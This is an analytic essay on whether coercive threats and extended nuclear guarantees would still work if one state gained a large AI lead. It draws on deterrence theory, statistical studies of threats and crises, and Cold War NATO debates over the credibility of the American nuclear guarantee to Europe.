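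The Vietnam War shows how hard it is to make a state obey for long by bombing it. In December 1972, the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong to make North Vietnam accept a ceasefire. North Vietnam signed one the next month. Chamberlain counts this as successful coercion, but Sechser does not, because the terms were almost identical to those North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier. In 1975, after American forces had left, North Vietnam conquered the South despite the ceasefire.

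In 2001, the United States demanded that Afghanistan's Taliban rulers hand over Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, and they refused. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months, but the Taliban kept fighting and returned to Kabul in August 2021 as the Americans left. American technology made the initial victory quick, but the Taliban only had to outlast an occupation that the United States did not want to continue forever.

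These wars fit a longer trend that Ivan Arreguín-Toft describes in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005). When one side was far more powerful, the weaker side won about one in eight wars in the first half of the nineteenth century, but slightly more than half in the second half of the twentieth. He credits strategy, arguing that weak armies do better when they avoid the direct battles that suit a stronger opponent, for instance by waging guerrilla war. A state leading in AI would remove much of that advantage if it could find every fighter hiding in a forest or a city.

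### Taking instead of asking

A state that fails to get something by threatening can take it instead. The political scientist Daniel Altman compares its options to an armed robber's. The robber can threaten to shoot unless the victim hands over a wallet, which is coercion. He can kill the victim and take it, which is brute force. Or he can snatch it and hope the victim doesn't give chase, which is a fait accompli.

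States that want territory mostly seize it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports Altman's figures for 1918 to 2016, when states took territory by fait accompli 112 times but obtained it through public threats only 13 times. Since 1945 the figures are 82 and two. The 112 include 28 attempts by the victim to take the land back immediately. Excluding those leaves 84 cases, more than six times the number of successful threats. Few threats succeeded even though states often made them. Territory featured in 123 of the 210 threats that Sechser collected, although he and Altman use different definitions.

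A fait accompli works only if the victim would rather accept the loss than fight, so the territory has to be small. Argentina misjudged this in 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, as described in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), finds that large conquests have become less common since 1945, while small seizures have continued.

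This gives an AI leader a way around Indonesia's refusal. It could land troops on a thinly populated island near the Strait of Malacca, surround it with drones and start building the base. Indonesia would then have to choose between accepting the loss and attacking a much stronger force. Indonesia can take little reassurance from the record of failed threats, because the leader would no longer need its agreement.

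Seizure is less useful when the demand is for a change of policy, such as cutting tariffs or admitting weapons inspectors. Of the threats Sechser studied, 99 included a demand for a policy change. To get that kind of concession without the government's consent, the leading state would have to replace the government and then make sure that officials obeyed the new one.

### If AI made occupation cheap

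AI could conceivably make a long occupation sustainable. The United States left Afghanistan partly because staying required soldiers and money for years. If drones did the patrolling and AI systems ran the ports and tax offices, an occupier would need fewer soldiers and less help from the population. A strategy of outlasting the occupier would then fail, and Sechser's point that force is "not cheap enough" would no longer hold.

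An AI leader that could easily occupy countries would have less use for threats, and the poor record of threats would be a weaker guide to how much it could control. None of the wars in these datasets tests this possibility, since Sechser's data end in 2001 and Haun's in 2011. An AI lead of a few months would probably not make occupation easy.

Such a leader would face another problem if it still preferred to negotiate. Cebul and colleagues argue that coercion requires a believable promise as well as a believable threat. Indonesia must believe that the leader will attack if it refuses and leave it alone if it agrees. Greater power makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military campaign against his regime.

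Cebul and colleagues tested the idea by asking Americans how they would respond to an imaginary confrontation with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, participants found its threats more credible but its promises less so. A history of Chinese restraint made the promises more credible. But the participants were citizens of a nuclear superpower, so their answers may be a poor guide to how the government of a weak state would behave.

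An AI leader could also make its promises easier to believe. Haun recommends involving other countries in the negotiations and carrying out agreements in stages. The leader could, for example, pay rent in advance and let a third country inspect the base. A leader known for keeping such agreements would be more likely to get the next one.

Distrust alone would not make refusal worthwhile, though. In the earlier example, Indonesia gained by fighting because the leader's losses cut the chance of a second demand from 80 to 10 per cent. If machines did the leader's fighting and it could easily replace them, those losses might not discourage it at all. Indonesia would then lose 23 by fighting (15 from the war and 8 from the likely second demand), but still only 18 by giving in. It would do better to hand over the base, even though it didn't believe the leader's promise to stop there.

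## The case that a guarantee holds while the patron can retaliate

Japan, unlike Indonesia, has a nuclear guarantee from the United States. One school of thought holds that this guarantee would still protect Japan if China were far ahead in AI. On this view, even a small chance that the United States would fight a nuclear war for Japan would be enough to deter China, because the damage to China would far outweigh anything it could gain.

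The argument assumes that the United States can still retaliate. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could remove that ability.

### A war that could slip out of control

The obvious objection to a nuclear guarantee is that honouring it might be suicidal. If China seized Japanese territory and the American president responded with a nuclear strike, China could destroy American cities, and few people would expect a president to accept that for Japan's sake.

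Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, offered an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The patron only has to threaten to join a conflict that neither side fully controls, rather than threaten to start a nuclear war.

Suppose Chinese missiles hit an air base on Okinawa and kill some of the Americans stationed there. The United States sends ships and aircraft, and China's better drones destroy many of them. American commanders then strike launch sites on the Chinese mainland, and one missile hits a radar that China also uses to detect nuclear attacks. Chinese leaders can no longer tell whether a nuclear strike is coming. Each step has made nuclear war more likely, even though the president has not decided to destroy any Chinese city. China could foresee this danger before it fired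 the first missile.

Schelling applied the idea to Europe in a 1962 article, "Nuclear Strategy in Europe". According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, he thought the main value of American nuclear weapons near the front was the possibility of losing control, rather than any help they might give in winning a land war.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made a similar argument in 1979. He said the American guarantee to Europe depended on the American troops there and the obvious risk that a large battle between them and Soviet forces would become a nuclear war. It had never depended, he said, on the United States having a better nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union. He later used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that large, survivable arsenals produce by existing, regardless of either side's war plans.

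The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack, winning battles no longer keeps a country safe. AI might help China win the battle for Okinawa, but it could not protect Shanghai from nuclear retaliation. Jervis expected this mutual vulnerability to favour defenders of the status quo, because states usually care more about keeping what they have than about taking something new.

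### How small the chance can be

Suppose that conquering part of Japan is worth G to China if the United States stays out, and that nuclear retaliation would cost China L. China thinks the probability of retaliation is p. If leaving Japan alone is worth zero, the expected value of attacking is:

(1 − p)G − pL

China does better by not attacking when this is below zero, so when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

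p > G/(G + L)

If China would lose 99 times what it hoped to gain (G = 1, L = 99), any probability of retaliation above one per cent is enough to deter it. If it would lose only nine times what it hoped to gain, the probability would have to exceed ten per cent.

China's military strength can affect the threshold only through G, China's gain from conquest minus its losses in the war. If AI reduced those losses, G would rise, but doubling G from 1 to 2 only raises the threshold from one per cent to just under two. A large change in the conventional balance could therefore make little difference.

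The size of L is more open to dispute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics think that even if an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of a large arsenal, the rest would do so much damage that its partial success would hardly matter. Others, including many American officials over the years, think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If the second group is right, an AI leader that could intercept most of the missiles fired at it would face a smaller L, and the patron's threat would have to be more believable to deter it.

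The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a rough calculation of this kind. In November 1958 he gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to a treaty under which they would leave West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. Before he met President Kennedy in June 1961, he told colleagues that he did not believe the United States would risk a suicidal war over the city, and he put the chance that there would be no war at more than 95 per cent (Radchenko 2021, *The Berlin Crisis, Ukraine, and the 5 Percent Problem*). But he complained that American decisions had "no logic", so he could not be sure.

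Kennedy refused to give way. That August, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped East Germans from escaping through the city but left the Western troops in place. Radchenko concludes that Khrushchev was unwilling to run the remaining risk of less than five per cent. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, also gave five per cent as the credibility needed to deter the Soviet Union. By the formula, a five per cent risk of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker that would lose more than 19 times as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain.

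West Berlin is a useful precedent because the Western garrison could not have held the city. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* reports that Schelling doubted an early threat of all-out nuclear war could deter an attack there. He found it just as hard to imagine the United States giving up after losing a conventional battle, and the danger lay in what might happen between those two extremes.

The Berlin crisis is weaker evidence about a patron that has fallen behind. In 1961 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and led it in most military technology. The Wall had also solved Khrushchev's most urgent problem, so he had less to gain from forcing the Western powers out. And he had at first treated his estimate of the odds as a reason to keep pushing.

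### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the attacker's own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong. If the true chance of retaliation is two per cent but Chinese leaders think it is half a per cent, they may attack when the true risk would have deterred them. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so a leader who wanted to attack could easily persuade himself that the risk was zero.

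An attacker may also expect to lose something by leaving the ally alone, which makes it harder to deter. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, use a more general version of the calculation that compares the attacker's expected value of attacking with its value of not attacking. Suppose China expected to lose 4 by waiting, perhaps because Japan was about to build its own nuclear weapons. The threshold would rise to (G + 4)/(G + L), or five per cent in the original example.

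A gradual attack is even harder to deter. Suppose China takes the territory in a hundred pieces, each worth 0.01. Deterring each seizure would take about a 0.01 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the chance is only half that, every seizure is worthwhile. China could take all hundred pieces at a total risk of about 0.5 per cent, even though a one per cent risk would have deterred it from taking everything at once.

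The probability of retaliation also depends on what the patron does. It can station troops with the ally or bring them home, and after an attack it can still decide to stay out. Even if the patron's weapons don't change, its politics can reduce the risk to an attacker. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that America's guarantees were losing credibility because the Trump administration was openly reconsidering its alliances.

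### Whether the balance of nerves protects allies

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", which favors the state that cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. They give Russia and North Korea as examples. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can do little to make it give way on the issues it cares about most.

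Some statistical evidence supports this case. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to turn to violence. But nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

These arguments concern states defending themselves with their own nuclear weapons. North Korea's government would be fighting for its own survival, whereas the United States would be fighting for Japan's. Schelling recognised this difference in *The Art of Commitment*. He wrote that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought Churchill had checked whether it was worthwhile, but that "many territories are just not worth a war". Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to give up unnecessary guarantees, argues that nuclear threats on an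 ally's behalf are less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to the patron.

The same arithmetic applies to the patron. Suppose keeping Japan safe is worth V to the United States, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of L for it, the same as for China. The United States would then accept a risk of up to V/(V + L) to protect Japan, and China would accept up to G/(G + L) to get what it wanted. With L = 99 and G = 1, China would accept at most one per cent. If V were 3, the United States would accept almost three per cent, and China should back down first. If V were 0.5, the United States would back down first, at about half a per cent.

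**The patron therefore has to care more about protecting the ally than the attacker cares about taking it.** If China threatened Japan, for example, the United States would not have to care about Tokyo as much as Los Angeles. China would also be risking its own cities, and for someone else's territory. If Jervis is right, the defender will usually care more. The United States also has bases in Japan, and its other allies would be watching how it responded. But it might not care more than China if China regarded the territory as its own, or if China's leaders feared losing power by backing down.

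So the balance of resolve can protect allies, but less reliably than it protects the nuclear powers themselves. The political scientist Robert Powell's model of nuclear crises implies that conventional strength may also matter more than a simple comparison of resolve suggests.

### Threatened attacks from 1900 to 1980

Huth and Russett studied 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third, the patron, tried to deter the attack. The patron was more likely to succeed if it had close economic and political ties to the threatened state and if the local military balance favoured the defence. When they tested their four measures of military power separately, the local balance was by far the strongest predictor, and it remained significant when they added the others.

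They found no systematic link between successful deterrence and having nuclear weapons, a favourable overall strategic balance or a formal alliance. This counts against the view that a small chance of nuclear war is enough to deter an attack. Alliances did seem to matter once deterrence had failed, because patrons were more likely to go to war for formal allies than for other states.

Huth (1988) studied 58 cases in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* and reached a similar conclusion about military power. Deterrence was more likely to succeed if the patron could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. If China could use AI to seize Okinawa before American reinforcements arrived, it might remove the form of protection that has the strongest evidence in these studies.

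### Why crises are a misleading sample

These studies include only cases where an attacker has already made a threat. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains why this can make a good guarantee look useless. If everyone expects the patron to fight, opportunists leave its ally alone. The few states that still threaten the ally are the most determined and the hardest to stop.

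Suppose 100 states would like to seize land from an ally, and ten of them are willing to fight the patron for it. If the guarantee is strong, only those ten make threats, and perhaps two later back down, so a researcher would record a success rate of 20 per cent. If the guarantee looks weak, all 100 make threats, and perhaps 60 back down when the patron unexpectedly sends troops, so the recorded success rate would be 60 per cent. Yet the weak guarantee leads to 40 attacks and the strong one to eight.

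Fearon illustrates this with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting little resistance from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt sent a large fleet to the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although there was little reason to believe he would go to war. In 1914 the German chancellor thought there was at least an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, and supported Austria-Hungary anyway. Russia's military preparations then convinced German leaders that it would fight, but they did not back down.

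The same problem helps explain a dispute over Huth and Russett's later data. They counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Their critics Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases as genuine tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger evidence that each side was serious. Fearon points out that this standard would leave them with cases involving the most determined attackers, whom threats were least likely to stop.

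Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed data of this kind with a model in which each side anticipates what the other will do. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances and the balance of forces all affected whether deterrence succeeded. The finding that local forces matter is therefore not just a product of the older method. Fearon's argument weakens the evidence against nuclear guarantees, but it does not show that they work.

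### Alliances with nuclear-armed states

A better test would include states that nobody threatened, since a guarantee may work mainly by preventing threats. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, compared how often states were attacked, depending on whether they had a nuclear-armed ally and whether they hosted its nuclear weapons. They identified 23 publicly known foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000.

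Having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best ways to avoid an attack, and worked far better than an ordinary military alliance. This is the best statistical evidence that nuclear guarantees work. Hosting the ally's nuclear weapons made no detectable difference, which suggests that Japan loses little by having no American nuclear weapons on its soil.

The result for hosting is harder to reconcile with Schelling's view of weapons near the front, because putting them there should make it easier to lose control. One explanation is that the alliance already makes the risk of nuclear war high enough. If a one per cent risk deters an attacker, raising it to three per cent adds no deterrence. But hosting would also make no difference if the alliance deterred attackers for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

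Those reasons could include the patron's conventional strength. Huth and Russett cite a study by Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss of conflicts from 1815 to 1965, most of which took place before nuclear weapons existed. Small states allied with a major power were less likely to be threatened, and threats against them were less likely to lead to war. In Fuhrmann and Sechser's period, the two most important nuclear patrons, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had the strongest conventional forces. A patron that fell far behind in AI might keep its nuclear weapons but lose its conventional advantage, and the record does not show how much protection its allies would then lose.

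## The case that an outmatched patron would not be believed

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what would happen if the United States lost the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They think the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because Americans would have too little at stake there to risk their own cities.

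The South China Sea is an easy case for the argument because the United States claims none of the disputed reefs, and many of them have no civilian population. Japan is a harder case because it has more than 120 million people, an explicit American guarantee and about 50,000 American troops. But similar reasoning could apply to Japan if China's conventional forces were so much stronger that the United States could save it only by using nuclear weapons first.

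Western Europeans had this argument with the United States from 1957 to 1987. NATO believed the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces, and planned to compensate by using nuclear weapons first. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, Europeans began to fear decoupling, in which the Americans would let a war destroy Europe as long as it spared their own country.

### Massive retaliation and Sputnik

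In 1952 NATO set a target of 96 divisions, but its members soon decided that they could not afford so many and that American nuclear weapons were cheaper. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely on its ability to retaliate instantly "by means and at places of our choosing". Under this policy, called massive retaliation, a Soviet invasion could lead to a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union even if the invaders used no nuclear weapons. The threat was easy to believe while the Soviet Union had few ways to strike American cities.

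On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a type of rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviets had only a handful of these missiles for the next few years, but Europeans could see that defending Europe would one day put New York at risk.

President Eisenhower responded by basing more nuclear weapons in Europe. Britain received 60 Thor missiles, Italy 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15, all within range of the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Eisenhower wanted to go much further, and hoped Europeans would eventually defend themselves with their own nuclear weapons so that American troops could go home. If Trachtenberg is right, Eisenhower himself doubted that the American guarantee could last in its existing form.

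The missiles did not solve the problem. They stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to fuel, so a surprise attack could have destroyed them. In October 1962 President Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiters from Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis, without telling the Turkish government. Removing obsolete missiles did little military harm, but the deal showed that a president might bargain away an ally's protection when American cities were in danger.

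### De Gaulle's doubts

Pierre Gallois, a retired French air force general, argued in *The Balance of Terror* (1961) that no state would risk its own destruction for another, so nuclear weapons had made alliances almost worthless. He thought a medium-sized country could still protect itself with a small arsenal, as long as it could do more damage than its conquest was worth. This idea is called proportional deterrence.

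Rearranging the earlier condition for deterrence, p > G/(G + L), shows how much damage (L) retaliation must do for a given chance of retaliation (p) and gain from conquest (G):

L > G(1 − p)/p

If Soviet leaders saw a 1 per cent chance that the United States would retaliate for France, the threatened damage would have to be more than 99 times what France was worth to them to deter them. If they saw an 80 per cent chance that France would retaliate for itself, damage of more than a quarter of what France was worth to them would be enough. But Gallois had no proof that the chance would be so high. France would be threatening a country that could wipe it out, and a French president might prefer occupation to annihilation.

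Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in France in 1958, shared some of these doubts. In 1959 he asked Eisenhower for a "three-headed directorship" of NATO, in which France would join the United States and Britain, according to the New Statesman (2021). Eisenhower put him off, partly because he feared upsetting West Germany.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), de Gaulle told Kennedy in Paris that year that NATO dated from a time when the United States had a practical monopoly on nuclear weapons. Now, he said, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and an American president would find it extremely hard to use nuclear weapons first. He thought the United States would use them only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He also feared a war in which smaller nuclear weapons devastated Europe while both superpowers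 escaped unharmed. *The Tangled Fates of Pittsburgh and Paris* (Pauly, 2017) quotes another passage from the American records, according to which de Gaulle had asked whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris.

Kennedy answered that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that any attack on Europe would automatically be an attack on the American troops there. De Gaulle replied that he believed Kennedy, but asked whether anyone could be sure. He doubted that even the American president knew when he would use nuclear weapons.

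Kennedy then asked how France would convince the Germans that it would use its own nuclear weapons to defend them. De Gaulle had told him that France, too, would use nuclear weapons only if it felt directly threatened. De Gaulle could answer only that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States did to France's. Any plan to replace the American guarantee with a French one still faces this problem, and de Gaulle's argument is weaker for Poland, which is farther from France than Germany is.

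A separate State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records that Kennedy promised de Gaulle at their closing meeting to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so imminent that American survival was at stake. De Gaulle welcomed the promise but did not change his plans. France put its first nuclear bombers into service in 1964 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966.

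However, distrust of the United States does not fully explain the French bomb. French governments had been working on one before de Gaulle returned to power, and he told Kennedy that the French would not obey a state that left their defence to others. He also called the alliance essential and American nuclear power a major part of the free world's defence. He evidently valued the guarantee but did not want France's survival to depend on it.

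### McNamara and flexible response

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the threat of massive retaliation was too extreme to be convincing. His alternative was flexible response, which in 1961 meant meeting a Soviet attack at first without nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. The White House wanted officials to consider waiting even longer to use them.

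McNamara presented his strategy to NATO ministers at a secret session in Athens in May 1962. He said an all-out nuclear war would kill tens of millions on both sides. If war came, he argued, the United States should try to hit Soviet military forces and spare Soviet cities, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare Western ones. He also said NATO needed stronger conventional forces so that it would not have to choose between losing territory and starting a nuclear war. He repeated much of this publicly a few weeks later in his *"No Cities" Speech* (1962), and argued against relying on small national arsenals like the one France was building.

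He had a reasonable point, since a threat to meet a small attack with a limited response is easier to believe than a threat to destroy civilisation. But Europeans feared that the longer the United States was prepared to fight without nuclear weapons, the more of Germany a conventional war would destroy, and the less Soviet leaders would fear for their own country. De Gaulle had already told Kennedy that raising the nuclear threshold must mean that in some cases the United States would not use nuclear weapons.

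Kennedy had replied that he only wanted better control. Some American battalions in Europe had nuclear weapons, and a local clash over Berlin might lead someone to use them. But Schelling thought the danger of a war slipping out of control was what would deter an attacker. Kennedy made the world safer by reducing the chance of an unintended nuclear war, but he may also have weakened the guarantee a little.

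The United States tried to reassure its allies with words and information. At Athens, the American and British governments gave "firm assurances" that their strategic forces would keep protecting the alliance, according to the communiqué reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017). The United States also pressed its allies to pay for more conventional forces. In *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara* (1963), McNamara reaffirmed the American commitment and chided the Europeans for spending too little on defence.

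NATO finally adopted flexible response in December 1967, after France had left the integrated command. Under this strategy, NATO would first try to stop an attack with whatever forces were suitable, then escalate deliberately, possibly with a few nuclear weapons, and launch an all-out nuclear attack only as a last resort. NATO did not specify how long it would wait before moving from one stage to the next, so Americans could assume a long delay and Germans a short one.

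This worked well enough as diplomacy to remain NATO's strategy until 1991. It left open whether a president would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe, but in Schelling's view that was acceptable as long as Soviet leaders could not rule out their use.

### The fleet with an American veto

West Germany worried American officials more than any other ally, because it was the most exposed to a Soviet attack and had the industry to build a bomb. In 1954 it had promised not to produce nuclear weapons on its territory. When Kennedy met Chancellor Konrad Adenauer in November 1961, he wanted to know whether Adenauer would keep that promise (Wilson Center, *Memorandum of Conversation, Private Conversations Between the President and Chancellor Adenauer, 'Germany'*, 1961). According to Badalassi and Gloriant's *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, West Germany's renunciation led to a bargain in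 which it got American protection and American weapons on its soil, but only a marginal say in how the United States would use them.

The Multilateral Force was an attempt to give West Germany and other allies a larger role. In its best-known version, the allies would have jointly owned 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, and each ship's crew would have come from at least three countries. The idea struggled to attract support from the start. Time's *NATO* reported in 1962 that the scheme for a NATO nuclear force was "virtually dead" before the Athens meeting began. The United States revived it that December, but President Johnson stopped pushing for it at the end of 1964.

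The American veto was the central problem. If a president would not fire American missiles to save Hamburg, he would not release the fleet's missiles either. Removing the veto would have given West Germany a say in starting a nuclear war, which the Soviet Union and several NATO members strongly opposed. De Gaulle had told Kennedy in 1961 that giving Polaris missiles to NATO would change nothing fundamental, because they would remain under American control. Time's *France* reported that in January 1963 he also rejected an American offer to sell Polaris missiles to France, an offer he had earlier called "interesting and important".

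American officials had meanwhile come to believe that they caused some of the tension by telling their allies so little about nuclear plans, according to *A nuclear education*, a history of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The group, a consultative body, first met in 1967 and proved much more durable than the proposed fleet.

### Parity and Schmidt's lecture

During the 1960s the United States could still hope to do much more damage in a nuclear war than it suffered, but that hope faded as the Soviet arsenal grew. *SALT and the Strategic Balance* (Barnaby, 1972) records that the two countries signed their first strategic arms agreements on 26 May 1972. One agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years and let the Soviet Union keep more of them, though American missiles carried more warheads. The other limited each country to two missile defense sites, so neither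 could protect most of its cities.

The agreements made nuclear war between the superpowers less likely, but they worried some Europeans. If the two strategic arsenals cancelled each other out, Soviet advantages within Europe would matter more. The Soviet Union was also deploying a new mobile missile there, the SS-20, which carried three warheads and could hit any capital in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States.

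Schmidt (1977), then West German chancellor, famously warned in a London lecture that arms control limited to the superpowers' strategic weapons would weaken Western Europe's security unless the alliance also dealt with Soviet military superiority in Europe. He did not ask for new American missiles, and would have been content with fewer Soviet weapons.

Europeans said less about these fears in public. In January 1979 the British, French and West German leaders endorsed the SALT II strategic arms treaty, despite reports that they had strong reservations about it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979). Public statements are a poor guide to how far an ally trusts its patron, because the ally needs the patron's goodwill and might encourage the enemy by voicing doubts.

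Henry Kissinger, who had left office as secretary of state in 1977, told an audience of Americans and Europeans in Brussels in September 1979 that allies should stop asking the United States for strategic assurances it could not possibly mean. If it did mean them, he said, it should not want to carry them out, because doing so would risk destroying civilisation. Kissinger was arguing for stronger nuclear and conventional forces in Europe, so he had a reason to make the existing guarantee sound weak, but he had also spent eight years helping presidents give such assurances.

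### The Euromissile decision

On 12 December 1979 NATO agreed to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe from 1983. It also offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union, so the plan became known as the dual-track decision.

| Host country | Pershing II ballistic missiles | Ground-launched cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 | 96 |
| Britain | 0 | 160 |
| Italy | 0 | 112 |
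| Belgium | 0 | 48 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 108 | 464 |

The missiles could hit Soviet territory from Western Europe, and only the American president could order their launch. If he fired them, the Soviet Union might well retaliate against the United States. An invasion that threatened to overrun the missile bases would also force him to decide quickly whether to fire the missiles. Both effects made it harder to keep a war within Europe.

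NATO planners chose to deploy fewer missiles than the Soviet Union had SS-20s, because matching them might have given the impression that Europe had a separate nuclear balance and could fight its own nuclear war. A smaller force made sense only as a link to the much larger arsenal in the United States.

Critics thought the missiles would have the opposite effect. They feared that a president might fire them from West Germany and hope that the Soviet Union would retaliate only there. In October 1981 President Reagan made this fear worse by saying he could imagine the two sides using nuclear weapons against troops in the field without either superpower launching an all-out attack. De Gaulle had described a similar war to Kennedy 20 years earlier.

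Hundreds of thousands of people protested in West Germany in October 1983. The following month the West German parliament approved the missile deployment, although most of Schmidt's party voted against it. Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks, and the first Pershings arrived. Allied governments had stuck to their plan under heavy pressure, which was good evidence of their resolve. But many of the people the missiles were meant to protect felt less safe, and the Netherlands never received its share.

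### Missile defence, Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on ways to shoot down ballistic missiles. A working shield should have made the American guarantee easier to believe, because a president whose cities were safe could defend Hamburg at much less risk. Many Europeans disliked the plan anyway. The shield might not stop tanks or short-range missiles, so a war could still destroy Europe while Americans stayed safe. A Soviet shield could also make the small British and French arsenals useless. In 1985 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, warned against building a new Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

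Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had already persuaded Reagan in December 1984 to agree that the United States would negotiate before deploying any such defences. The technology never became good enough to test that promise. Howe's warning was about cost and countermeasures, but a fear like the earlier one of a Soviet shield would return if a state that led in AI could build interceptors in large numbers.

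At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons but failed to agree, mainly because of missile defence. Reagan had not consulted his allies. Abolition would have left them facing Soviet conventional forces without the nuclear threat they had relied on for more than 30 years. Thatcher flew to the United States the next month and got Reagan to confirm that NATO would still depend on nuclear deterrence. This calmed the immediate alarm, but the allies had seen that a president could put their guarantee in doubt over a weekend, without any change in the military balance.

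The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which followed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States eventually destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The treaty removed the SS-20s, as Schmidt had wanted, but also the American missiles that NATO had deployed to prevent decoupling. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's departing military commander, objected for that reason. Many of the shorter-range weapons that remained could hit only targets in East or West Germany. The West German and American governments were still arguing about replacing them when the Cold War ended.

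### What 30 years without an attack can prove

The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO country, but it may never have wanted to, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the nuclear guarantee deterred it.

How much the peace between 1957 and 1987 proves about the guarantee depends on how likely a Soviet attack would have been without it. Suppose a good guarantee made peace certain. If the chance of an attack during those 30 years was 10 per cent without the guarantee, peace was 90 per cent likely even with a worthless guarantee, and only 1.1 times as likely with a good one. If the chance of an attack was 80 per cent, peace was five times as likely with a good guarantee as with a worthless one.

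The historians Vojtech Mastny and Malcolm Byrne published a collection of documents from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in *A Cardboard Castle?* (2005). One of them, a plan from 1964, called for the Czechoslovak army to fight its way into France within about nine days. The planners assumed that NATO would attack first and use nuclear weapons, so the plan is not evidence that the Soviet Union intended to start a war. It does suggest that Soviet planners took Western nuclear use seriously, though armies also prepare for things they consider unlikely.

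The behaviour of allies is easier to observe. After France tested its first bomb in 1960, no other European member of NATO acquired its own nuclear weapons. Pauly points out that American efforts to reassure allies failed in France but succeeded in most other places. But even this evidence is ambiguous for West Germany, the most important case. It could have stayed non-nuclear with very little confidence in the United States, because building a bomb would have broken a promise it made in 1954 and might have provoked the Soviet attack it feared.

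The European record counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' case, though it does not show that the guarantee was convincing. Gallois expected alliances to become almost worthless once American cities were exposed to Soviet nuclear attack. Yet NATO survived 30 years of that exposure, and most of its members kept relying on the American guarantee even though their own leaders often doubted it.

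### How far the precedent applies to an AI lead

A patron that fell behind in AI could be in much the same position as NATO during the Cold War. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect that if automation gives one side a large conventional advantage, the weaker side may feel compelled to rely more on nuclear weapons. An American president who could no longer win a conventional war over Japan would have to threaten to use nuclear weapons first, as Eisenhower did for Germany. Japan would doubt, as de Gaulle did, that the United States would carry out the threat, and the United States could respond with more troops, more consultation or new missiles on Japanese soil.

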